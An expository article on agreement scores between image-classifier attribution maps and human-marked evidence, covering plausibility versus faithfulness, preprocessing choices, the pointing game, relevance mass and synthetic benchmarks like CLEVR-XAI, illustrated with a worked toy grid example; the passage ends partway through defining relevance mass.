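# Metrics for comparing model attribution maps with evidence marked by people

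## Attribution maps, human marks and an example scene

An attribution map gives each pixel in an image a number for its contribution to a model's output, according to some explanation method. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa "cat", the map might have high values over the ears and whiskers and values near zero over the sofa. Software usually displays the numbers as a coloured overlay, which is why many papers call the map a heat map or saliency map.

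Researchers often judge these maps by asking people to mark the part of the image that shows the cat, then computing a number from the map and the marked region alone. Any such number is an agreement score. It measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people regard as the evidence. A separate property, faithfulness, is how well the explanation matches what the model relies on. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia note in *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) that a high agreement score does not establish faithfulness.

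According to Karagoz and colleagues, an agreement score depends on five choices: the explanation method, the kind of mark, the statistic, whether the statistic uses the map's graded values or a yes-or-no version, and the cut-off that produces the yes-or-no version. Two papers can both report agreement with experts but differ on all five choices.

### Where the numbers come from

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution method as a rule that takes a model and an input and returns one number for each input feature. Together, the numbers divide the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. In an image, the features are the pixels, or the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Most attribution methods used for images belong to four families.

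- Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, a common variant, adds up these slopes along a path from a reference image (often plain black) to the real one, and its values sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two.
- Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM take the coarse grids of activity in a late layer of the network, add them together with weights that reflect their influence on the chosen class, drop whatever is negative, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.
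- Propagation methods, of which layer-wise relevance propagation is the best known, start from the output value and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.
- Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image; RISE averages over thousands of random masks; LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies.

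Karagoz and colleagues examined 15 attribution methods and found that class-activation maps consistently form compact regions, while gradient methods produce patterns ranging from edge-like lines to scattered dots, depending on the data.

Sarpong and Commey stress that all of these methods depend on assumptions. Integrated Gradients requires a reference image and occlusion requires a replacement for the hidden pixels, and a different choice gives a different map. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A poor match with human marks may therefore come from the explanation method, even when the model used exactly the evidence that people would have used.

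### How people mark evidence

The most direct procedure is to have people outline the evidence. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) gave ten people a tablet, a stylus and 100 photographs, and asked them to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the portion without which they could not recognise it. Mohseni and Ragan then summed the ten outlines into a weighted mask, which gives a pixel more weight the more people enclosed it.

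Many statistics, however, require a yes or no for each pixel, so researchers with several annotators often keep only the pixels that enough of them chose. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of eight datasets, includes lung scans marked by up to four radiologists and counts a pixel as part of a nodule if at least half of them agreed.

Merging works well when annotators have the same thing in mind and differ only about its edges, but less well when they have different things in mind. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed three experts photographs with a composition label, such as "diagonal" or "rule of thirds", and asked them to select the visible regions that explain why the label applies. The experts could choose several disconnected regions, including background or empty space. For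 a photograph with a strong horizon, one expert may select the sky and another the ground, which are both sensible answers but share no pixels. Dadras and colleagues publish a simple majority mask and a second version made after inverting any mask whose inverse agrees better with the first expert's. They had to invert at least one mask in about half of the "horizontal" tasks.

Their agreement figures use the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical regions). Pairs of experts averaged 0.743 before any inversion, with 0.95 for "rule of thirds" and only 0.53 for "pattern". Comparing one expert with the aligned consensus of the other two gave 0.867. Figures like these help in judging a map's score, since a map can hardly match the marks better than another expert would.

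Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but they also include some of what surrounds the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 photographs with exact outlines and also converted each outline to the smallest upright rectangle around it. On average, the outlined objects fill 18% of the image and the rectangles fill 59%.

A point is the simplest mark. Karagoz and colleagues derive every kind of mark from a single outline: the filled region, a thin band along its boundary, a box around each connected piece, and, for 2D images, a small disc centred on the pixel deepest inside. The object stays the same, but the set of "correct" pixels changes, and the explanation method that appears to do best often changes too.

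Some marks don't involve a judgement about evidence. In three of their eight datasets, Zhang and colleagues use the object's silhouette in place of a human explanation. A silhouette shows where a cat is, but nobody had to decide which parts of the cat distinguish it from a dog. Mohseni and Ragan's participants had to make a judgement close to that one. A map that highlights only the cat's face will lose points against the silhouette for leaving out the tail.

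Even complete knowledge of a scene does not settle which pixels count as evidence. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated images, so the position of every object and every logical step needed to answer each question are known. For a question that singles out a small brown sphere and then refers to other objects of the same size, the paper still offers several sets of relevant pixels: those of the sphere alone, the sphere and the other small objects, or every object selected at any step of the reasoning, including a large cylinder.

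### Steps before scoring

A raw attribution map usually needs processing before it can be compared with a marked region. Many methods return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found no consensus on how to merge them, so it tested ten rules and reported, for each explanation method and each metric, the rule that gave the highest score.

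Researchers must also decide how to handle negative values, which generally mean that the pixel counted against the answer. For example, a map might have four cells with the values 8, 0, 0 and −2, of which people marked only the first. Setting negative values to zero gives the first cell 100% of the total, while taking absolute values gives it 80%. Adding 2 to every cell, so that the lowest becomes zero, reduces the share to 71% and gives positive values to two cells that contributed nothing.

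Papers differ in how they treat negative attribution values. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values, as does *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), where the models predict a quantity and the size of an effect matters more than its direction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) sets negative values to zero. This seems the better match when people have marked evidence for an answer, because their marks don't include evidence against it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) provides a little empirical support. It used attribution scores to predict where people look in a scene while they listen to a sentence. The expected effect appeared in all four models when negative scores were set to zero, in three when scores were shifted, and in two when they were rescaled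 exponentially. This was a single task about gaze, so the result should not carry much weight for other tasks.

Normalisation puts maps from different methods on a common scale. Min-max scaling, which Nishankar and colleagues use, sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Dividing by the sum, as in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, makes the values add up to 1 and keeps their proportions. Min-max scaling changes the proportions whenever the lowest value is above zero, and a single extreme pixel can squeeze all the others towards the bottom of the scale. The neuroimaging researchers scale to the 99th percentile instead, which limits the influence of extremes. They also smooth the map and widen the target region by 2 millimetres, so a near miss lowers the score less.

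The map and the marks must also be the same size. In most of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM yields a grid of 7 by 7 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers a block of 1,024 pixels. Enlarging the grid by smooth interpolation gives a more pleasing picture but can put values where the method found none. In an example from *TAB* (2024), cubic interpolation of attention maps produced peaks over patches whose own value was close to zero. Copying the nearest value avoids this but leaves visible squares.

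As an optional last step, a researcher can turn the graded map into a set of pixels, called a thresholded map, by keeping only the highest values, either those above a fixed level or a fixed fraction such as the top 10%. Hard scoring compares this set with the marked region, and soft scoring uses the graded values. Suppose a map has the value 0.9 at one marked pixel, 0.6 at one unmarked pixel, and zero elsewhere. Under soft scoring, 60% of the total value (0.9 out of 1.5) is inside the marked region. Under hard scoring, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps both pixels, so half of them are inside, while a cut-off of 0.7 keeps only the marked pixel, so everything is inside. Real maps can be as sensitive to the cut-off. When Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, raised it from 0.3 to 0.7 on images of skin lesions, the average overlap for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.090 to 0.020.

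### Counting hits and misses

If G is the marked region and T is the thresholded map, each pixel falls into one of four groups. True positives lie in both T and G, false positives only in T, false negatives only in G, and true negatives in neither. Mohseni and Ragan counted the first three for maps from LIME. Precision, the fraction of highlighted pixels that people had marked, was 39%. Recall (also called coverage), the fraction of marked pixels that the maps highlighted, was 58%.

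The area share, which doesn't depend on the attribution map, is the number of pixels in G divided by the number in the whole image. It equals the probability that a pixel picked at random is marked, which makes it a natural baseline. A random pixel would fall inside the boxes of Nishankar and colleagues 59% of the time and inside their outlines 18% of the time.

### The example scene

A small artificial scene lets readers check every statistic by hand. The image is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, 400 in all, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left. The marked region consists of a 4 by 4 block in rows and columns 3–6 and a 2 by 2 block in rows and columns 15–16. Together, the blocks contain 20 cells, an area share of 5%. They could represent two people in a photograph, one near the camera and the other far away, with the question "Are these two people looking at each other?"

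The example compares four attribution maps. Each map has the same positive value in every cell it highlights and zero everywhere else, so there are no negative values to handle, and any cut-off between zero and that value gives the same thresholded map.

| Map | Highlighted cells | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 380 |
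| Shifted map | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 360 |
| Stray-cell map | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 379 |
| Blurred map | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 300 |

The one-region map highlights only the large block. Every cell it highlights is evidence, and it omits only four evidence cells. But those four cells make up the whole second person, and seeing one person is not enough to tell whether two people are looking at each other. The map therefore omits half of the pieces of evidence, even though it omits few of the cells.

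In the shifted map, both blocks sit four columns too far to the right. The number, sizes, shapes and spacing of the regions are correct, but none of the highlighted cells are marked. The large block starts in column 7, directly beside the marked block that ends in column 6. The small block lies in columns 19–20, two empty columns away from its marked counterpart. A person looking at the overlay would probably guess what the map was meant to show and suspect an alignment error.

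The stray-cell map reproduces the marked region exactly and adds one cell in the bottom left corner, at row 20 and column 1, far from both blocks. Most viewers would take the extra cell for noise.

The blurred map widens each block by two cells on every side, so the large block becomes 8 by 8 cells and the small one 6 by 6. It covers all the evidence, keeps the two regions apart, and centres each correctly. But it also highlights four unmarked cells for every marked one, and it makes the second person look more than half as large as the first, when the marked areas have a ratio of one to four. Maps enlarged from a coarse grid often look like this. A radiologist who wants to overlook nothing might still prefer the blurred map to the one-region map, while someone who wants to know exactly which cells mattered would prefer the one-region map.

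## Whether agreement with people says anything about the model

### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, which is broader than whether it matches the evidence they marked. Using an agreement score to measure plausibility therefore assumes that people find a map convincing when it highlights what they would have marked. The paper defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. This definition was written for language models but also applies to image models.

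An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that is trained on sentences written by people and then writes a sentence explaining each of a model's decisions. The program learns to sound like a person, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to what the model computed. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for this judge. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because one purpose of an explanation can be to persuade the listener.

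Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they tend to trust the model when it is right, and their decisions improve even though every map misrepresents what the model relied on.

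Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by looking at the explanation, since anyone who could would already understand the model and not need an explanation. They also reject tests that rely on the correct answers, because an explanation should account for wrong predictions too. That objection applies to regions marked by people. If a classifier labels a cat "dog", an outline of the cat doesn't show which pixels led to "dog".

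They add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it always loses something, and no method would pass if perfect faithfulness were required. Researchers still have no settled way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use various proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model. For images, a common proxy is the deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in the model's output.

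### The argument from the form of the score

There is a short argument that no agreement score, however high, can establish faithfulness:

1. An agreement score depends only on the attribution map and the marked region.
2. A method could output the marked region, or something very close to it, without consulting the model.
3. That map would be the same for every model, but models differ in what they rely on, so the map would be unfaithful to some of them.
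4. A perfect score is therefore compatible with an unfaithful map.

By definition, an agreement score depends only on the attribution map and the marks people made, so replacing the classifier while keeping both leaves the score unchanged. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this point about two popular scores, which measure agreement with an annotation but not whether the model's output depends on the annotated region.

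A program that outlines cats in photographs would satisfy the second premise. It could serve as the "explanation" for any cat classifier and would get excellent scores. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the more general point that a method that favours the foreground will score higher, whatever the model does.

Real attribution methods use the model's gradients, internal activity or outputs, but some depend on the model less than one would expect. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, repeats an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputes the maps at each stage. Some methods still produce coherent-looking maps when the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that such methods mostly detect contours, and the contours of an object in a photograph often coincide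 with what people mark. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) includes a similar randomisation check because a method may do well on both agreement scores and deletion tests while being largely independent of the model.

The example scene illustrates the third premise. Suppose a model answers "Are these two people looking at each other?" from the pose of the near person alone, because in its training images a person turned sideways was usually looking at somebody. The one-region map is faithful to this model, and the stray-cell map, which highlights both people, is not. If another model compares the two faces instead, the stray-cell map is more faithful, apart from its one stray cell. Coverage is 80% for the one-region map and 100% for the stray-cell map with both models.

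The argument shows only that a high agreement score doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the model. Agreement and faithfulness could still be correlated in practice. Researchers have studied this by comparing agreement scores with deletion tests and with the performance of people who use the maps, as in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021).

### A classifier that recognises cats by the grass

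An agreement score can also be low when the map is faithful. Fel gives the example of a model that uses grass to identify a cat. A good explanation method would highlight the grass, which would lower its agreement score.

In this example, people have marked a cat that fills 20% of the image's pixels. Relevance mass, a common score, is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the marked region. The table compares a perfectly faithful map with one that copies the cat's silhouette, for each of three models.

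| What the model relies on | Relevance mass of the faithful map | Relevance mass of the silhouette map |
|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 0% | 100% |
| 70% grass, 30% cat | 30% | 100% |
| Cat only | 100% | 100% |

A map with the same value at every pixel would score 20%, so for the model that relies only on grass, the faithful map scores lower than this uninformative one.

The middle column also shows that if researchers knew the map was faithful, the score would measure how much the model relies on the marked region. In practice they usually know neither the map's faithfulness nor the model's reliance, and must infer both from one number. A score of 30% could mean that the model relies too little on the marked region, or that it relies on the region as it should but the attribution method produced an inaccurate map.

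Models of this kind exist. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites earlier findings that leading image classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and detected a "herd of sheep" in an empty hilly landscape. In medical images the cue may be less obvious. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* uses a set of brain scans in which the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

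Maps with low agreement may be the most useful ones for finding faults in a model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers shouldn't avoid implausible explanations, since these may reveal an implausible mechanism in the model. A developer who chooses the explanation method with the highest agreement score risks choosing the one that best hides such mechanisms.

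### When agreement is worth measuring

Agreement is the right target when the map is meant to locate something for a person. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans labeled "nodule" or "no nodule", then uses its attribution maps to show radiologists where to look. A map that highlights the nodule serves this purpose, even if the classifier relied on something else. The same applies when researchers use attribution maps to produce object outlines without having people draw them.

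Agreement arguably also measures how easy a map is to understand. *ExSum* (2022) treats agreement with human expectations as part of "understandability", which it separates from correctness. For example, a map that highlights scattered background pixels in a photo of a cat may be correct but harder to understand than one that highlights the cat's face.

Agreement can be evidence of faithfulness if there is independent reason to think that the model and the people rely on the same parts of the input. For example, a classifier that recognises cats on sofas, roads and snow can't be relying on grass alone. If its map highlights only the background, it will score low on agreement with people who marked the cat, and something is probably wrong with the explanation method.

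A high agreement score is stronger evidence that a map is faithful when fewer unfaithful maps score high. Suppose a map has a 50% chance of being faithful before it is scored, and 90% of faithful maps pass some threshold of agreement. If 80% of unfaithful maps also pass, because most of the photographs have one large object in the middle, then passing raises the probability that the map is faithful only to 53%. If only 10% of unfaithful maps pass on a different set of images, passing raises it to 90%. Images with several objects, only one of which is relevant, are therefore better for this test than images of single objects.

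Changes in the model can also affect agreement. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that models trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the image tend to produce more plausible maps. Fel trained models to imitate human explanations and found that their accuracy improved as well. These results suggest that agreement sometimes reflects a real change in what a model relies on. But a heat map that concentrates more on a tumour doesn't by itself show that the tumour's pixels have the most influence on the output. To find out, a researcher has to change those pixels and see how the output changes.

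### Images built so that the evidence is known

The main exception to the argument comes from artificial data. If researchers build the images themselves, they can arrange matters so that a successful model has to use the marked region. This requires three conditions:

- Within each image, only the marked region carries the answer.
- The model demonstrably solves the task, on images that it didn't see in training.
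- No other cue exists, including cues that help only in combination with the marked region.

Under these conditions, a model that answers correctly must be getting the answer from the marked region, so a faithful map must highlight at least part of that region. The score is still computed from the map and the marks, but the marks now carry information about the model. A faithful map need not cover the whole object, though, because a model may identify a sphere from half of its surface. A score based on whether most of the attribution lies inside the region is therefore safer here than one that requires full coverage.

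CLEVR-XAI, published in 2020, was an early benchmark of this type. Its 10,000 images each show 3 to 10 objects of random colour, size, shape and material on a plain grey surface. The easiest version has 39,761 questions about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the marked region is that object. The researchers trained a Relation Network, then among the best models for this task, and it answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. They scored maps only for correct answers.

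Questions have an advantage over ordinary labels because the relevant object changes with the question even when the image stays the same, so a method that simply highlights objects will often highlight the wrong ones. The table gives the average relevance mass for several methods, first with only the relevant object marked and then with every object marked.

| Method | Object in question | All objects |
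|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tuned each method on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a reference image in the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. A user with real photographs has no marks of this quality to tune on and might well choose the black image.

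The researchers also tested their assumption that the model relies on the object in question. A network might infer an object's shape partly from its shadow, which lies outside the marked region, but only the object itself should reveal its colour. So they repeated the analysis with colour questions alone. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that shadows did not distort the results much.

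The benchmark's ranking contradicts the randomisation experiments. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation failed their tests and Grad-CAM passed, but on CLEVR-XAI Guided Backpropagation did well and Grad-CAM came last. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* suggests that networks with scrambled weights are too far from the actual prediction problem for a precise comparison.

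Another explanation is that the two tests detect different faults. Guided Backpropagation put 0.58 of its attribution on the object the question asked about and 0.72 on all objects together, so the right object received about four fifths of the attribution that fell on objects. If a method ignored the question and treated all objects equally, that share would be between a tenth and a third. The question can affect the map only through the network, so Guided Backpropagation was clearly responding to the network here. It can do so and still produce tidy contours from a random network when the image contains a single object.

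Even on this benchmark, an accurate attribution map may not score 1.0. The best method put 0.85 of its attribution on the target object and most of the rest on other objects. The score rose to 0.90 when the researchers kept only the answers that the network gave with almost full confidence. Some of the attribution outside the target may therefore correctly reflect the network's use of the wrong object as well as the right one.

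### Graded references

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, wanted to test the size of the attribution values as well as their position. They placed simple shapes on textured backgrounds and derived a graded reference map from the rule that generates the labels. One dataset uses the same striped background in every image, another uses the same wood texture, and a third draws on 5,640 textures. They trained a separate network on each dataset until its predictions were nearly perfect, which they call essential for a fair comparison.

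Thirteen methods were compared on two statistics. Transport distance is the work needed to rearrange one map's values into the other's, and 0 means perfect agreement. Shared mass is the amount the two maps have in common after each is scaled to a total of 1, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Distance, stripes | Shared mass, stripes | Distance, many textures | Shared mass, many textures |
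|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

Methods that pass a signal backwards through the network did best overall, which fits the results from CLEVR-XAI. But distance and shared mass can rank methods differently even against the same reference. On the striped images, Guided Backpropagation came first of the 13 methods by distance and seventh by shared mass, while Grad-CAM came sixth by distance and second by shared mass. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that shared mass is more sensitive to small values scattered over the background, which the striped images cause.

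The poor results for LIME and RISE may be due more to the network than to the evidence. If a network was trained on only one background, its output may change unpredictably when these methods hide parts of the image. RISE's distance improved from 0.913 to 0.302 on the varied textures, which supports this explanation, since a network trained on thousands of backgrounds has presumably learned to ignore them.

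### Taking the reference from the model

The benchmarks described so far derive their references from the data, and rely on the model's accuracy to connect the data to the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. They build their reference from the latter. If the output for an image is f(x), and the output after removing part j is f(x without j), then the importance of the part is

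g(j) = f(x) − f(x without j).

For images, the framework uses silhouettes of artificial birds made up of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Removing a part normally creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, which can make the model's response hard to interpret. The framework avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. The model doesn't have to be perfect, because if it relies on the wrong part, the reference will reflect that. The bird classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.89.

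None of the six methods tested on the birds matched the reference well. Integrated Gradients had a shared mass of 0.380 and LIME 0.293. A different statistic measures how well a map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for guessing. On that statistic, LIME scored 0.932 and Integrated Gradients only 0.510. LIME divides the image into segments before scoring them, so it could easily separate the bird from the background. Its low shared mass indicates that it was much worse at dividing the credit among the bird's parts.

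This approach removes the main weakness of agreement scores, because the reference changes when the model changes. However, the reference also depends on the chosen intervention. Suppose a model can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail alone. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero even though the model relies on them.

The choice of intervention can also favour particular methods. In an experiment with tables of numbers, the researchers defined a feature's importance as the change in output when that feature drops by one step out of a hundred. This is almost exactly what a gradient measures, since a gradient is the response to a tiny change. The plain gradient scored 0.980 on shared mass, compared with 0.560 for LIME. That score confirms that the gradient measures small changes well, but it is little evidence that small changes are the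 right thing to measure.

### A feature with no information that the model needs

The condition that no other cue exists also rules out features that have no statistical relationship with the answer but still improve a model's predictions. Statisticians call these suppressor variables, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) studies them.

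Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, where x1 is a signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. The correct answer is the signal. The signal and the noise are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Signal | Noise | x1 = signal + noise | x2 = noise | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
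| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x2 doesn't help, because the signal is +1 half the time for each value of x2. Knowing only x1 gives the answer when x1 is 2 or −2, but when x1 is 0 both answers are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. The model x1 − x2 is right every time. Any model that is always right must use x2, because x1 is 0 in both middle rows.

People asked to mark the evidence would mark x1, the only input related to the answer. In the second row, however, the model's output of +1 is 0 from x1 plus 1 from x2. A faithful map of these contributions puts all of its attribution on x2, so its relevance mass is 0%. This is the lowest possible agreement score, even though the model is perfect and the map describes it correctly.

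In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, though both get the disease equally often. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the reading. A doctor who sees that sex was important to the prediction may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex. Similarly, in an image of a mole, the shade of the surrounding skin might help a model correct the mole's apparent colour for the lighting, even if the shade is not a direct sign of cancer.

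To test common attribution methods, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal affects the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the answer affects the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left. When the signal was strong, the classifier was nearly perfect, and LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner. Wilming and colleagues count this as an error because they hold that a feature should be called important only if it has a statistical relationship with the answer.

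Methods that measure this relationship did not highlight the corner. One such method, the linear activation pattern, uses the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the four-row example, the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the method gives x2 no importance. This describes the data correctly but the model poorly, because the model's output changes whenever x2 does. The choice between LIME and the activation pattern depends on whether the user wants to learn about the classifier or the disease.

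Suppressor variables may affect controlled benchmarks too. The grey surface in CLEVR-XAI carries no information about the colour of a sphere, but the lighting varies from image to image, and a network could use the surface to correct for it. Attribution on the background would then be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as a mistake. Restricting the test to colour questions doesn't rule this out, because lighting alters colour. One could test this directly by changing the brightness of the surface, leaving the objects as they are, and seeing whether the network's answers change.

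## Peak hits and attribution mass

The simplest agreement score depends only on whether the highest point of an attribution map lies inside the marked region. Related scores measure how many of the top pixels, or what share of the attribution, fall inside it. Papers that propose a new attribution method often report at least one of these scores.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test whether a map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph. They give the attribution method a category that is present in the image, such as "frisbee", and find the pixel with the highest value. If that pixel lies on any of the frisbees that annotators marked, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each category,

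accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over all categories.

The pointing game has some practical advantages. A map can score a hit without covering the whole object, and researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. Because they supply the category, the classifier's prediction errors don't affect the score.

The rule needs a way to handle ties when several pixels share the highest value, as they do in every map of the example scene. Real maps have ties when a method caps its values. In the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi limit values to the range from 0 to 1 and average "the localization of the maximum points". This could mean averaging the positions of the tied pixels and scoring the resulting point, or scoring each tied pixel and averaging the hits. A third option is to use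 the first tied pixel in reading order, as common software functions do by default.

| Map | First in reading order | Average position | Average of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stray-cell map | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Blurred map | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Averaging the positions of tied pixels works badly when the evidence lies in more than one place. Even a map identical to the marked region would miss, because its average position is row 6.7 and column 6.7, just outside the large block. To avoid this, the scores below average the hits of the tied pixels, which gives the same expected result as picking one of them at random.

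Zhang and colleagues also widen the marked region by a tolerance of 15 pixels in every direction. One of the methods they compared produced maps with only 7 values along the shorter side, so a peak could miss a small object just because the grid was coarse. The margin makes little difference to a large object, but it expands a square of 20 by 20 pixels to about six times its area.

If the example scene were 224 pixels wide, 15 pixels would be a little more than one cell. Widening both marked blocks by one cell in every direction raises the shifted map's score from 0 to 0.20, because one column of its large block now falls inside the widened area. The blurred map's score rises from 0.20 to 0.52, and reaches 1 with a margin of two cells.

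Papers also differ in how they average hits. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* keeps the 15-pixel tolerance but averages over images instead of categories. Suppose a test set has 90 photographs of dogs, with 81 hits, and 10 of remote controls, with 2 hits. The hit rate is 83% averaged over images and 55% averaged over categories. Averaging over categories, as the original version does, gives more weight to categories with few images.

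Large objects make the pointing game easy, and even a map that always peaks at the centre of the image can score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second score for difficult images, where the target category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Their best method scored 85.1% on all the images in one dataset and 72.3% on the difficult ones.

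### Counting more than one pixel

*CAMERAS* (2021) objects that the pointing game doesn't measure how precise a map is. A map for the class "frisbee" scores a hit if its highest pixel is on the frisbee, even if almost all its remaining attribution is on the crowd.

Top-K intersection looks at the K pixels with the highest values instead of only the first:

top-K intersection = (marked pixels among the top K) / K.

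Top-K precision is the fraction of a map's K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the marked region. With K = 1, it is the pointing game. A larger K makes the result less dependent on a single pixel, but a fixed K puts small regions at a disadvantage. If K is 1,000 and the marked region has 400 pixels, no map can score above 0.4.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a related score that fixes a percentage of the total attribution rather than a number of pixels. It takes the highest-valued pixels until they hold, say, 67% of the attribution, and counts each one as a hit or a miss. At 100%, it counts every pixel with a positive value, however small, so accuracy is usually very low.

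Relevance rank accuracy, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* introduced, sets K to the size of the marked region. With |G| for the number of pixels in G,

relevance rank accuracy = (marked pixels among the top |G|) / |G|.

The highlighted set and the marked region now have the same number of pixels, so precision and coverage are equal. A map scores 1 only if it ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one.

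Relevance mass doesn't require a map to match the object's boundaries, but rank accuracy partly does, although CLEVR-XAI presents both as free of this requirement. In the earlier example of a network that recognises a sphere from half of its surface, a map of that half alone would have a rank accuracy of about 0.5, even though none of its attribution lies outside the sphere.

Rank accuracy also ignores the size of the values. A map with the value 1.01 in the 20 marked cells of the example scene and 1.00 in the other 380 would look blank to a viewer, and only 5% of its attribution would lie inside the marked region. Its rank accuracy would still be 1, and the pointing game would also give it a perfect score, because both metrics depend only on the order of the pixel values.

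### Relevance mass

To compute relevance mass, let a(i) be the attribution of pixel i, with negative values set to zero. Then

relevance mass = (sum of a(i) over the pixels in G) / (sum of a(i) over all pixels).

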